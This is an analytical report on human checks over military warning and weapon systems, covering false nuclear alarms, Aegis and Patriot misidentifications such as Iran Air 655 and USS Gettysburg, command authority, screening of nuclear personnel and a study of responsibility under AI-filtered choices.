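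A similar error had occurred on 28 May, but it lasted six seconds, too short for anyone to act on it. After the 3 June alarm, engineers added software to recognise a repeat, while NORAD kept the equipment in the same configuration in the hope of finding the fault. The error returned on 6 June, the new software failed to catch it, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again. This time the duty officers recognised the error and kept the response below the level of a Threat Assessment Conference, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records.

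NORAD then changed the format of the test messages, added error checks and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC also changed its rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

A well-known story about November 1979 may belong partly to this alarm. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates heard this from Brzezinski and linked it to the exercise tape, but the hour and the repeated twos in the false count fit the alarm of 3 June.

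The direct sensor feeds made this error easy to expose. Borning worried that automatic "data fusion", which merges many sources into one picture, would leave people less time and less raw data for such comparisons. Hart and Goldwater found "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the data as false, and asked whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals. Repeated false alarms can also teach people to ignore a true one, a danger Brown raised with Carter.

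### The Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of an American land-based missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the warning bunker south of Moscow, judged the alarm to be false and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds triggered the alarms.

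Physics Today reports that Petrov doubted the warning mainly because he expected an American first strike to involve a barrage, not five missiles. This is sound Bayesian reasoning, since a real attack would rarely produce so few detections, while a faulty satellite easily could. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was still new.

Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, though under the protocol they were only a support service. If they told him this in the first few minutes, it proved very little, because American missiles would have been below the radars' horizon for about half of their 30-minute flight. Petrov therefore had to judge a single sensor's report before radar could check it. Sweeney (2022) reports in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that about 23 minutes passed before Petrov could be sure he was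 right.

It is uncertain whether Petrov broke the rules. History News Network's *Stanislav Petrov* calls his decision a breach of his instructions, but it reprints the BBC story, so it is not independent support. Petrov told the BBC that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting a strike, but that every second of delay left the leadership less time. Much of the detail comes from what he recalled years later.

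It is also unclear what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. He could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe him and then decide whether to wait for the radars. They might well have waited, but political tensions were high. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) points to the coming deployment of US missiles in Europe.

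### The Norwegian research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected it, and its speed and separating stages resembled those of a US submarine-launched missile. A single missile from nearby waters could have been meant to blind Russia's radars with a high-altitude explosion before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

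By most accounts, the alarm activated the briefcase through which President Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear launch. Officers tracked the rocket for about eight minutes before concluding that it was heading out to sea, away from Russia. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Some specialists suspect he exaggerated the episode, perhaps to distract from the war in Chechnya, so it is weak evidence of how close Russia came to a decision.

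The radar had detected a real rocket, so a second sensor would only have confirmed it. The Americans had met the same problem in March 1980, when Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes. In both cases, officers assessed the threat by following the track, and a shorter flight might not have given them enough time.

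Russia's satellites could still have helped in 1995 by showing that no missiles were leaving U.S. silos. By February 1999 that check was less dependable because only three of the satellites were active and the system was blind for nearly seven hours a day, as Pavel Podvig explains in the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies' *Discussion on the Current Status of Russian Early Warning System*.

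### Good checks or good luck

Brown told Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because the people in the system had correctly recognized the machines' errors. Borning was much more critical of military computing, but he also thought the country had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. GAO's 1981 report, however, said that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and GAO later testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

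These judgments are partly compatible. A launch was a long way off, but an American alert could have provoked a Soviet one. Borning thought Soviet observers might have noticed some of the American preparations on 3 June. The Pentagon detected no rise in Soviet readiness, but when reporters asked an assistant defence secretary about the danger of escalating alerts, he said he would duck the question.

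A rival explanation is that the checks worked because times were calm and individuals were willing to depart from procedure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes officers' scepticism in 1979 to low tension. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Sagan thought the American alarms could have gone much worse during a confrontation, or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same time.

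Calm relations fit the 1995 case well, but they cannot explain all four. Relations were already difficult in November 1979, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan by June 1980, and 1983 was among the tensest years of the Cold War. Disobedience could explain only Petrov's case, and the evidence that he disobeyed is thin. The American officers mostly followed their procedures, including the one that sent bomber crews to their aircraft because of a broken chip. In all four cases, somebody had a reason to doubt the alarm and enough time to act on it. This suggests the checks are useful, but it does not support Brown's confidence that they would catch everything. If each such alarm had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in disaster, all four would still end safely about 66% of the time.

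There is also little evidence of how the system would perform in a severe crisis, when both sides' forces are on high alert. Borning pointed out that nobody can test this safely. He also described a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when US commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Because everyone was already expecting trouble, the four mistakes seemed to confirm one another and together looked like preparations for war.

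Fear of losing missiles on the ground creates pressure to decide before the second sensor can report. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires when its sensors indicate an attack, without waiting for the first explosion. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a limited version in which the United States would launch about 50 missiles on evidence from several infrared satellites, without radar confirmation. The missiles could fly unarmed until they received a further command. Borning objected that this would abandon dual phenomenology. The Soviet Union would also see 50 missiles coming and might retaliate before learning that they were unarmed.

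## Commanders who authorise and can stop the system

Even when two sensors confirm a warning, an officer has to decide how to respond, and may have to stop an engagement that a crew or a machine has begun. Some command oversight happens years earlier, because US policy requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop or field them. Once a weapon is in service, commanders control it through standing orders and, during an engagement, live orders.

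### Standing orders

Rules of engagement change with experience. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), US commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules, which stressed that they could respond before being shot at.

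Air-defence crews also work under a weapons control status, which tells them how sure they must be of a contact's identity:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at contacts identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** fire at any contact not identified as friendly.

The status matters most for contacts that nobody can identify. An airliner with a broken transponder is fairly safe from a crew at weapons tight, but the same crew may shoot it down at weapons free. Self-defence is an exception to all of these limits, so a captain who sincerely believes an airliner is about to attack can fire under any status.

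On Aegis ships, officers can write some of their orders into the software as preset rules, which the US Navy calls doctrine statements. Each rule pairs a description of a track, or detected object, with an action. A simplified rule might cover any object within 20 miles that flies low, approaches at more than 500 knots and does not identify itself as friendly. The action might be to alert the crew, recommend a shot or fire. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires at every track that fits the description unless someone stops it. The captain has then made the main decision in advance for a whole class of objects and can only veto individual shots. The system also doesn't check anything the rule leaves out, such as an airline timetable.

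### Approval and silence

Under command by negation, a subordinate reports what he intends to do and goes ahead unless a superior objects. The US Navy uses this method widely because an admiral responsible for many ships cannot approve every shot at a missile that may arrive within a minute.

Whether a crew must wait for approval or may treat silence as consent has a large effect on errors. Suppose a superior answers in time on 70% of occasions and judges correctly in 90% of those answers. If the crew must wait for approval, a mistaken shot goes ahead only when the superior answers and is wrong, which happens 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1). If silence counts as consent, known as command by negation, the shot also goes ahead in the 30% of cases where no answer comes, for a total of 37%. However, the approval rule blocks 37% of justified shots, while command by negation blocks only 7%.

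A superior who does object can give several orders. "Cease fire" stops new shots but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if possible, destroy missiles in flight. Both orders depend on the superior realising within seconds that something is wrong.

### Answering for the result

International law holds commanders responsible for the unlawful orders they give and for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and did not try to prevent or punish. But courts judge a commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time. After the Second World War, a US tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway because he had believed, wrongly, that Soviet troops were about to pursue him.

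This standard is fair to officers whose staff or equipment misled them. It also means that a mistaken attack can kill hundreds of people without anyone having committed a crime. Armed forces can still impose sanctions when there is no criminal offence, for example by reprimanding an officer or removing them from command. No court or navy can punish the software, so formal responsibility stays with the commander however much of the work the software did.

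### The president's sole authority

Double verification in US nuclear command does not apply to the president, who decides alone. Neither the defence secretary nor Congress has a vote. Advisers would normally join a conference call first, but the president does not need their agreement.

This arrangement began partly as a restraint on the military. In August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. Later critics worried about the president instead. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. James Schlesinger, defence secretary during Richard Nixon's last months in office, later said he had told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the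 White House, although he had no clear legal power to block one.

Several proposals would require a second consent. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University suggested that the defence secretary should certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first is genuine, and that the attorney general should certify that it is legal. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced would go further and forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and authorised the strike.

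Opponents reply that the second person might be dead or unreachable when missiles are on their way, and that an enemy who knew this might be more tempted to strike. A president could also dismiss an official who refused. Some add that officers' duty to disobey illegal orders is already a safeguard. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, made this point to a Senate committee in 2017, but when a senator asked what would happen after such a refusal, he said he did not know exactly.

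The argument that a second consent would take too long is strong for retaliation, when the president may have only minutes to decide. It is much weaker for first use, because the United States would choose when to strike. Requiring a second consent only for first use would therefore sacrifice little speed, and it would guard against a reckless or unstable president. It would protect less against false warnings, because a president who launched on a false alarm would believe he was retaliating and could say the rule did not apply.

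### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Analysts recovered the ship's data tapes, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare the crew's memories with the second-by-second sensor record.

At 06:43 UTC Vincennes had opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at its helicopter. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and US intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The ship's identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

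In the table, distances are in nautical miles. The times of some spoken reports are estimates.

| Time (UTC) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported | What the captain heard and did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, sending code 6760 on a channel that civil aircraft use | "Unknown, assumed enemy" | He was directing the fight with the gunboats |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet, climbing | First radio warning to the aircraft | Still occupied with the gunboats |
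| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, code unchanged | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | He learned of a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 miles, about 7,000 feet | "F-14", though one officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft | He raised a hand to acknowledge the officer. The ship told headquarters it would fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | Some crew later recalled a descent | He held fire, partly because the aircraft was giving off no fighter radar signals |
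| 06:53 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet, climbing | Altitude falling, speed rising | He heard that the aircraft was descending towards him |
| 06:54 | 10 miles and 12,950 feet at launch | Several later recalled about 7,800 feet | He turned the firing key |

The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet, seven minutes and eight seconds after the radar first detected the plane. The airliner had climbed the whole way and stayed inside its air corridor.

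Fogarty could explain the military code fairly well. The supervisor's device sent its identification queries to a fixed patch of sky and did not follow the aircraft he had selected. He left it pointing at the airport for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground probably answered. The main Aegis computer never attached that code to Flight 655.

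The reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose own screen would have shown it climbing. He may have confused range with altitude, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort data to fit what they expect. At least one crewman remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the height of the falling airliner 33 seconds after the missile struck.

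The captain, Will Rogers, could not easily catch either error. The large displays in front of him did not show live altitudes, and he was watching the gunboats. He relied on an experienced air-warfare officer beside him, who passed on the report of a descent without looking at the readout on his own console. The officer later said that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers had moved this officer from the ship's usual air-defence post to a new position, and a less experienced man had replaced him there. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, concluded that this had in effect removed a double check.

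Rogers also took the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility. Half of the warnings went out on a military distress frequency, which airliners did not normally monitor. Others used the international distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to it. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 contacts, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Crews could easily learn from this to expect any aircraft they challenged to be military, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

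Anthony Less, the admiral commanding the task force, provided further oversight. He agreed to the engagement but told the crew of Vincennes to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he relied on the ship's own description of the aircraft as an F-14. The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, had tracked the same aircraft climbing. Two of the frigate's crew thought it was a regular passenger flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat. But Vincennes had just taken tactical command of Sides, and the published timeline contains no message passing that judgment on.

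### Trust in the machine or neglect of it

People have drawn opposite lessons from these seven minutes. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, written when parts of the inquiry leaked in 1988, reported that the investigators blamed the operators for misreading good radar data. Peter W. Singer, in his 2009 book *Wired for War*, described the crew as trusting its computer too much.

The tapes mostly support the first reading. Aegis had the right altitude and code throughout, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But the people who mattered most either misread the altitude or never checked it. This was not quite algorithm aversion, because nobody on Vincennes looked at the correct altitude and decided that the computer was wrong.

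Some evidence also supports Singer's reading. The false F-14 began with a real reading from an electronic device, which the supervisor trusted without allowing for how the device worked. An operator then typed "F-14" as a label on the large display, where a guess looked much like a measurement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out afterwards that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Fogarty also listed confidence in Aegis among the reasons Less agreed to the shot. Less therefore trusted the report partly because it came from an Aegis ship, although the crew had neglected the system's data.

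It is uncertain how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the final one "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought they were unlikely to have settled the issue, because the aircraft would still have been unidentified, silent and heading straight for the ship. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Crowe's argument is reasonable, but Rogers had already declined to fire at 20 miles, when he had heard almost everything else Crowe cited. At the airliner's speed, waiting gave him about another minute and a half, and the main new information he received in that time was the false report that the aircraft was descending.

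Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action against anyone. Crist sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to check his information, and the defence secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 after mistaking it for an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18, and the crew targeted a third jet but did not fire.

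This time the equipment had been failing. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* found repeated faults in the system that identifies friendly aircraft and in Link 16, the network ships and jets use to share their positions. Link 16 was down for about three hours that night, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting.

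The ship's records showed the identification fault, but a new watch had just come on duty in the control room, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members had not heard about it. They believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts during a Houthi attack. Unless a crew knows that the identification system is broken, it will take an unknown label as evidence of an enemy.

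Even so, investigators concluded the crew could have avoided the mistake. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that staff across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent it but did not speak up forcefully. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also blames a lack of joint training. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group whose air defence it was directing.

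Command by negation also failed. After someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, the battle watch captain on the admiral's staff gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. Investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. But Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so he would have had to hear of the error, believe it and get an order through almost at once. The second jet escaped when its pilot accelerated and the missile ran out of fuel.

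Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) notes that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. A rule such as "believe the computer" would probably have saved Flight 655 but would not have helped the jets over the Red Sea. Commanders need to know which systems are working at any given moment, and on Gettysburg that information was lost at a change of shift. The Navy later found the identification problem on other ships and told reporters it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

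The Navy also judged the two captains by different tests. Crowe defended Rogers by asking what a prudent officer would have done given "what was in his mind at the time". The Gettysburg investigators judged their captain's decision by all the information available to him and found it "neither reasonable nor prudent", although they accepted that his team could not help him understand the situation. The later test gives captains a stronger reason to find out whether their equipment and staff are reliable before a fight begins. It is also harsher, since an officer with under a minute to decide can't gather all the available information.

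It is not clear whether the Navy removed the captain as a result. Air Force Times and TWZ report that it relieved him in January 2025, while The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a normal two-year tour. The Navy says it took action against those involved but has not published details. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the carrier group.

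### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts four US fighter jets lost to apparent friendly fire since the war began. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that a pilot whom Kuwaiti forces had shot down by mistake was shot down again about a month later by a missile over Iran.

The latest of the four losses was an F-16 that crashed near Iran on 4 December 2026. *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that US Central Command has attributed the crash to friendly fire. In *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire*, DeCamp (2026) cites a New York Times report that investigators' leading theory was that another F-16 had fired. If so, this case differs from those of the two cruisers, because one pilot misjudged another aircraft and there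 was no large control room between the sensors and the trigger. The inquiry was still under way in early December, so it is too soon to say whether the fault lay in identification equipment, coordination or the pilots' orders.

### Responsibility without a real choice

Rogers and the captain of Gettysburg made their decisions using information that other people and machines had assembled. Their superiors had even less information and only seconds to object. Both captains still had to answer for the result, as did a Patriot battery's crew after similar errors in 2003. Officers who approve large numbers of computer-generated targets are in the same position many times a day.

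*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how such an arrangement affects people's own sense of responsibility. The 274 participants, recruited online, supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six to choose from and others with four, two or one. It always left the correct action available in the first nine emergencies. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before answering questions about who was to blame.

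Participants with only one available action felt clearly less responsible for the crash than the others. They also felt they had understood less and done less to cause it. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. But only the single-option group made better decisions, because the AI had in effect decided for them. These participants could still have refused, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

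The results are less clear about whether people shift blame to the machine. Faas and colleagues state in their abstract that judgments of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but in their results section they report a significant difference between participants with one option and those with six. Judgments of the developer's responsibility did not change.

The participants were not officers, nobody could get hurt, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible in law. Refusing also could not save the drone in the simulation, whereas a captain who holds fire may be making the right choice. Still, the single-option group resembles an officer whose screen shows one recommended strike to approve or decline. Such an officer may be fully accountable in law but feel much less responsible, which weakens one of the main reasons for having a commander in the loop.

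Giving the officer a second option might restore the feeling of responsibility but would not necessarily improve the decision, since participants with two options chose no better than those with six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by adding pseudo-choices, which make a person feel responsible without giving them any real control over what happens.

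## Selecting and training the people who operate it

The crews of USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg had rules to follow and superiors to ask, but the people on duty did not notice, or did not know, when to doubt the information in front of them. Armed forces try to prevent this by choosing operators carefully and by training and monitoring them.

### Screening for nuclear duty

The United States applies its strictest selection to people who work with nuclear weapons. Its Personnel Reliability Program covers missile and bomber crews, guards, technicians and staff who handle launch communications. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) puts the program's 1984 membership at about 104,000.

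The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* requires candidates to be US citizens with a security clearance, which investigators review every five years. Candidates must also be dependable, mentally alert and good at the technical work. A certifying official, usually the unit's commander, decides whether they qualify. This official reads the candidate's background investigation, health records and personnel file, then interviews the candidate, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). All candidates take drug tests, and those in some command-and-control posts can also face random polygraph tests.

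Monitoring continues after people pass, because people change. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires the certifying official to observe members frequently. Members must report any medical treatment that could affect their reliability, and any worrying behaviour by colleagues. Uniformed members take a drug test every calendar year. The official must be told immediately if a doctor prescribes a drug that could impair a member's judgment. A member who has been away and unobserved for more than 60 days goes through a records check and another interview before returning to nuclear work.

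An official with doubts about someone can suspend them at once, without starting a formal removal. A more senior official must approve decertification, the revoking of a member's certification. If the cause no longer exists, either official can request the member's reinstatement. The manual states that removal is not a punishment. The programme depends on people reporting their own problems, and few would do so if they expected it to end their careers.

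### 51,199 removals

Between 1975 and 1984, the armed forces removed 51,199 people from the programme, about 4.5% of its members each year. Drug abuse accounted for 33% of the removals, and physical, mental or character problems for 21%. The other reasons were crimes or contempt for the law (16%), poor attitude (13%), alcohol abuse (9%) and negligence (8%).

Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, found these figures disturbing. All of these people had passed the initial screening, so he inferred that many unstable people were handling nuclear weapons at any given time. But the figures also show that monitoring caught thousands of people the screening had missed, and a programme that never removed anyone would be more worrying.

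The number of people removed is weak evidence of how many dangerous people remain. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 members would one day do something dangerous, and that in a year the programme removes 90% of them along with 5% of everyone else. It would remove 90 dangerous people and 4,995 harmless ones, leaving 10 dangerous people at work. The total of 5,085 is close to the real annual figure, but many other assumptions would give a similar total, including some that leave far more dangerous people at work. This is one reason nuclear forces combine screening with two-person control.

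Abrams documented how unsuitable people stayed in the programme. A doctor could approve a candidate from medical records alone, although clinics kept psychiatric notes in separate files. Friendship and peer pressure discouraged members from reporting each other. Commanders short of staff had a reason to overlook problems. In 1969 an Air Force major admitted keeping three men on nuclear security duty despite knowing of their psychiatric problems, because he had too few people. In 1982 congressional investigators described an Army missile battalion in which drug dealers named 125 users, 23 of whom stayed in the reliability programme for lack of hard evidence. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who sold secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968, was also a member.

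Objective tests seem to have worked better than relying on colleagues. In May 1981 an aircraft crashed on the deck of the carrier USS Nimitz, killing 14 people, and autopsies found traces of marijuana in six of the dead deckhands. The Navy began large-scale urine testing, and the share of sailors testing positive for marijuana fell sharply. But no comparable test exists for poor judgment or divided loyalty. Abrams wanted standard personality tests and regular reviews by outside psychiatrists, partly because commanders are under the same stress as the people they assess.

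### Cheating on the launch officers' exam

Operators must be competent as well as reliable. US missile launch officers qualify by completing a course and stay certified through regular written tests, simulator sessions and evaluations. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly test, some of them by text message. Investigators had found the cheating during an inquiry into illegal drugs. The Air Force suspended about 90 officers, nearly half of the base's launch officers, including some who had known about the cheating but had not reported it.

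Most of the launch officers who cheated on the monthly test at Malmstrom could probably have passed honestly. The pass mark was 90%, and when the Air Force retested its launch officers after discovering the cheating, more than nine in ten passed. But commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100%. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, concluded after visiting the missile bases that the demand for perfection had created a climate of fear. The Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom, the head of the missile wing resigned, and the monthly test became pass or fail.

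Once everyone scored close to 100%, commanders could no longer use the test to tell which officers needed help. This does not show that the crews would have mishandled a real launch order, since they also practised in simulators under supervision. The scandal also exposed the weakness in peer reporting that Abrams had described almost 30 years earlier. Every officer involved had passed the reliability screening and had a duty to report colleagues, but the Air Force discovered the cheating by accident.

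Even honest drills can prepare people for the wrong emergency. Abrams gives the example of the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, who had practised for accidents in which only one thing went wrong. In 1979 several things went wrong at once, about 100 alarms sounded, and the operators took steps that made the accident worse.

### A British Tornado, March 2003

The US Army's Patriot crews faced a similar gap between drill and reality during the invasion of Iraq. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification query, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The Patriot missile killed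 both men on board the jet.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, lists a chain of causes:

- **Classification rules.** The software used broad criteria, drawn from anti-radiation missiles all over the world. The Tornado's descent fitted them. The inquiry thought that narrower criteria, matched to Iraq's actual weapons, would have been better.
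- **Identification.** The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification mode, though a power failure might have silenced that too.
- **Isolation.** Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
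- **Training.** Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training had covered generic threats, but had not focused on the specific threats from Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits when the threat is real may lose its radar and be killed, so the instruction to fire early had some justification. The US military's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

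### An American F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the Patriot software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this improvised safeguard failed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the Army's study of the shootdowns.

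On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the software was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that was flying nearby on its way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

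Accounts differ on what the computer got wrong. A press report in the AI Incident Database, based on the military's summary, says that the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Hawley says that radar interference created a false track, and that the interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile and found the jet instead. His version explains more of the sequence, but the Defense Science Board (2005) warned that the data were often too sparse to establish exact causes. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had reported an incoming missile. If Hawley is right and the same interference affected both, the second report added little independent evidence.

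In a third case of friendly fire, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery because he thought its radar belonged to the enemy.

### Right almost every time

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and hit eight and probably the ninth. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

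During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With so few missiles among so many aircraft, a system can identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases in which it fires. The batteries made two fatal mistakes, about one per 20,000 sorties, but they engaged only 11 targets (nine missiles and two friendly aircraft), so about 18% of their engagements were against their own side.

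The crews could have learned little from experience. About 60 batteries operated for 30 days, and there was one fatal mistake for every 900 days of battery operation. So most crews could have served through the whole war with no reason to doubt what their instructors had told them.

The board identified three shortfalls. The identification equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The various air-defence systems shared too little information, which left a battery "very much alone". Patriot's software, displays and procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack rather than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The operation was largely automatic, and the crews had learned to trust it. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software and displays as well as to training.

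Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the military buys and develops software, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases. The evidence fits this view quite well. Training did not produce the over-broad classification rules, and better-trained operators would still have had only a minute to catch the mistake. But the two explanations overlap, because operators have to recognise the faults that remain in the software, and the Patriot crews' training had discouraged them from looking for faults.

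### Why watching is harder than operating

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, but Patriot works much lower, where the traffic is dense and ambiguous. Hawley says that early studies found the automatic mode too brittle to use against aircraft, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews to leave that mode off. The Army later had to change this approach for ballistic missiles, because intercepting them is too fast and complicated for people to control each step. The system's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army overconfident. It then shortened training and staffed crews with less experienced operators.

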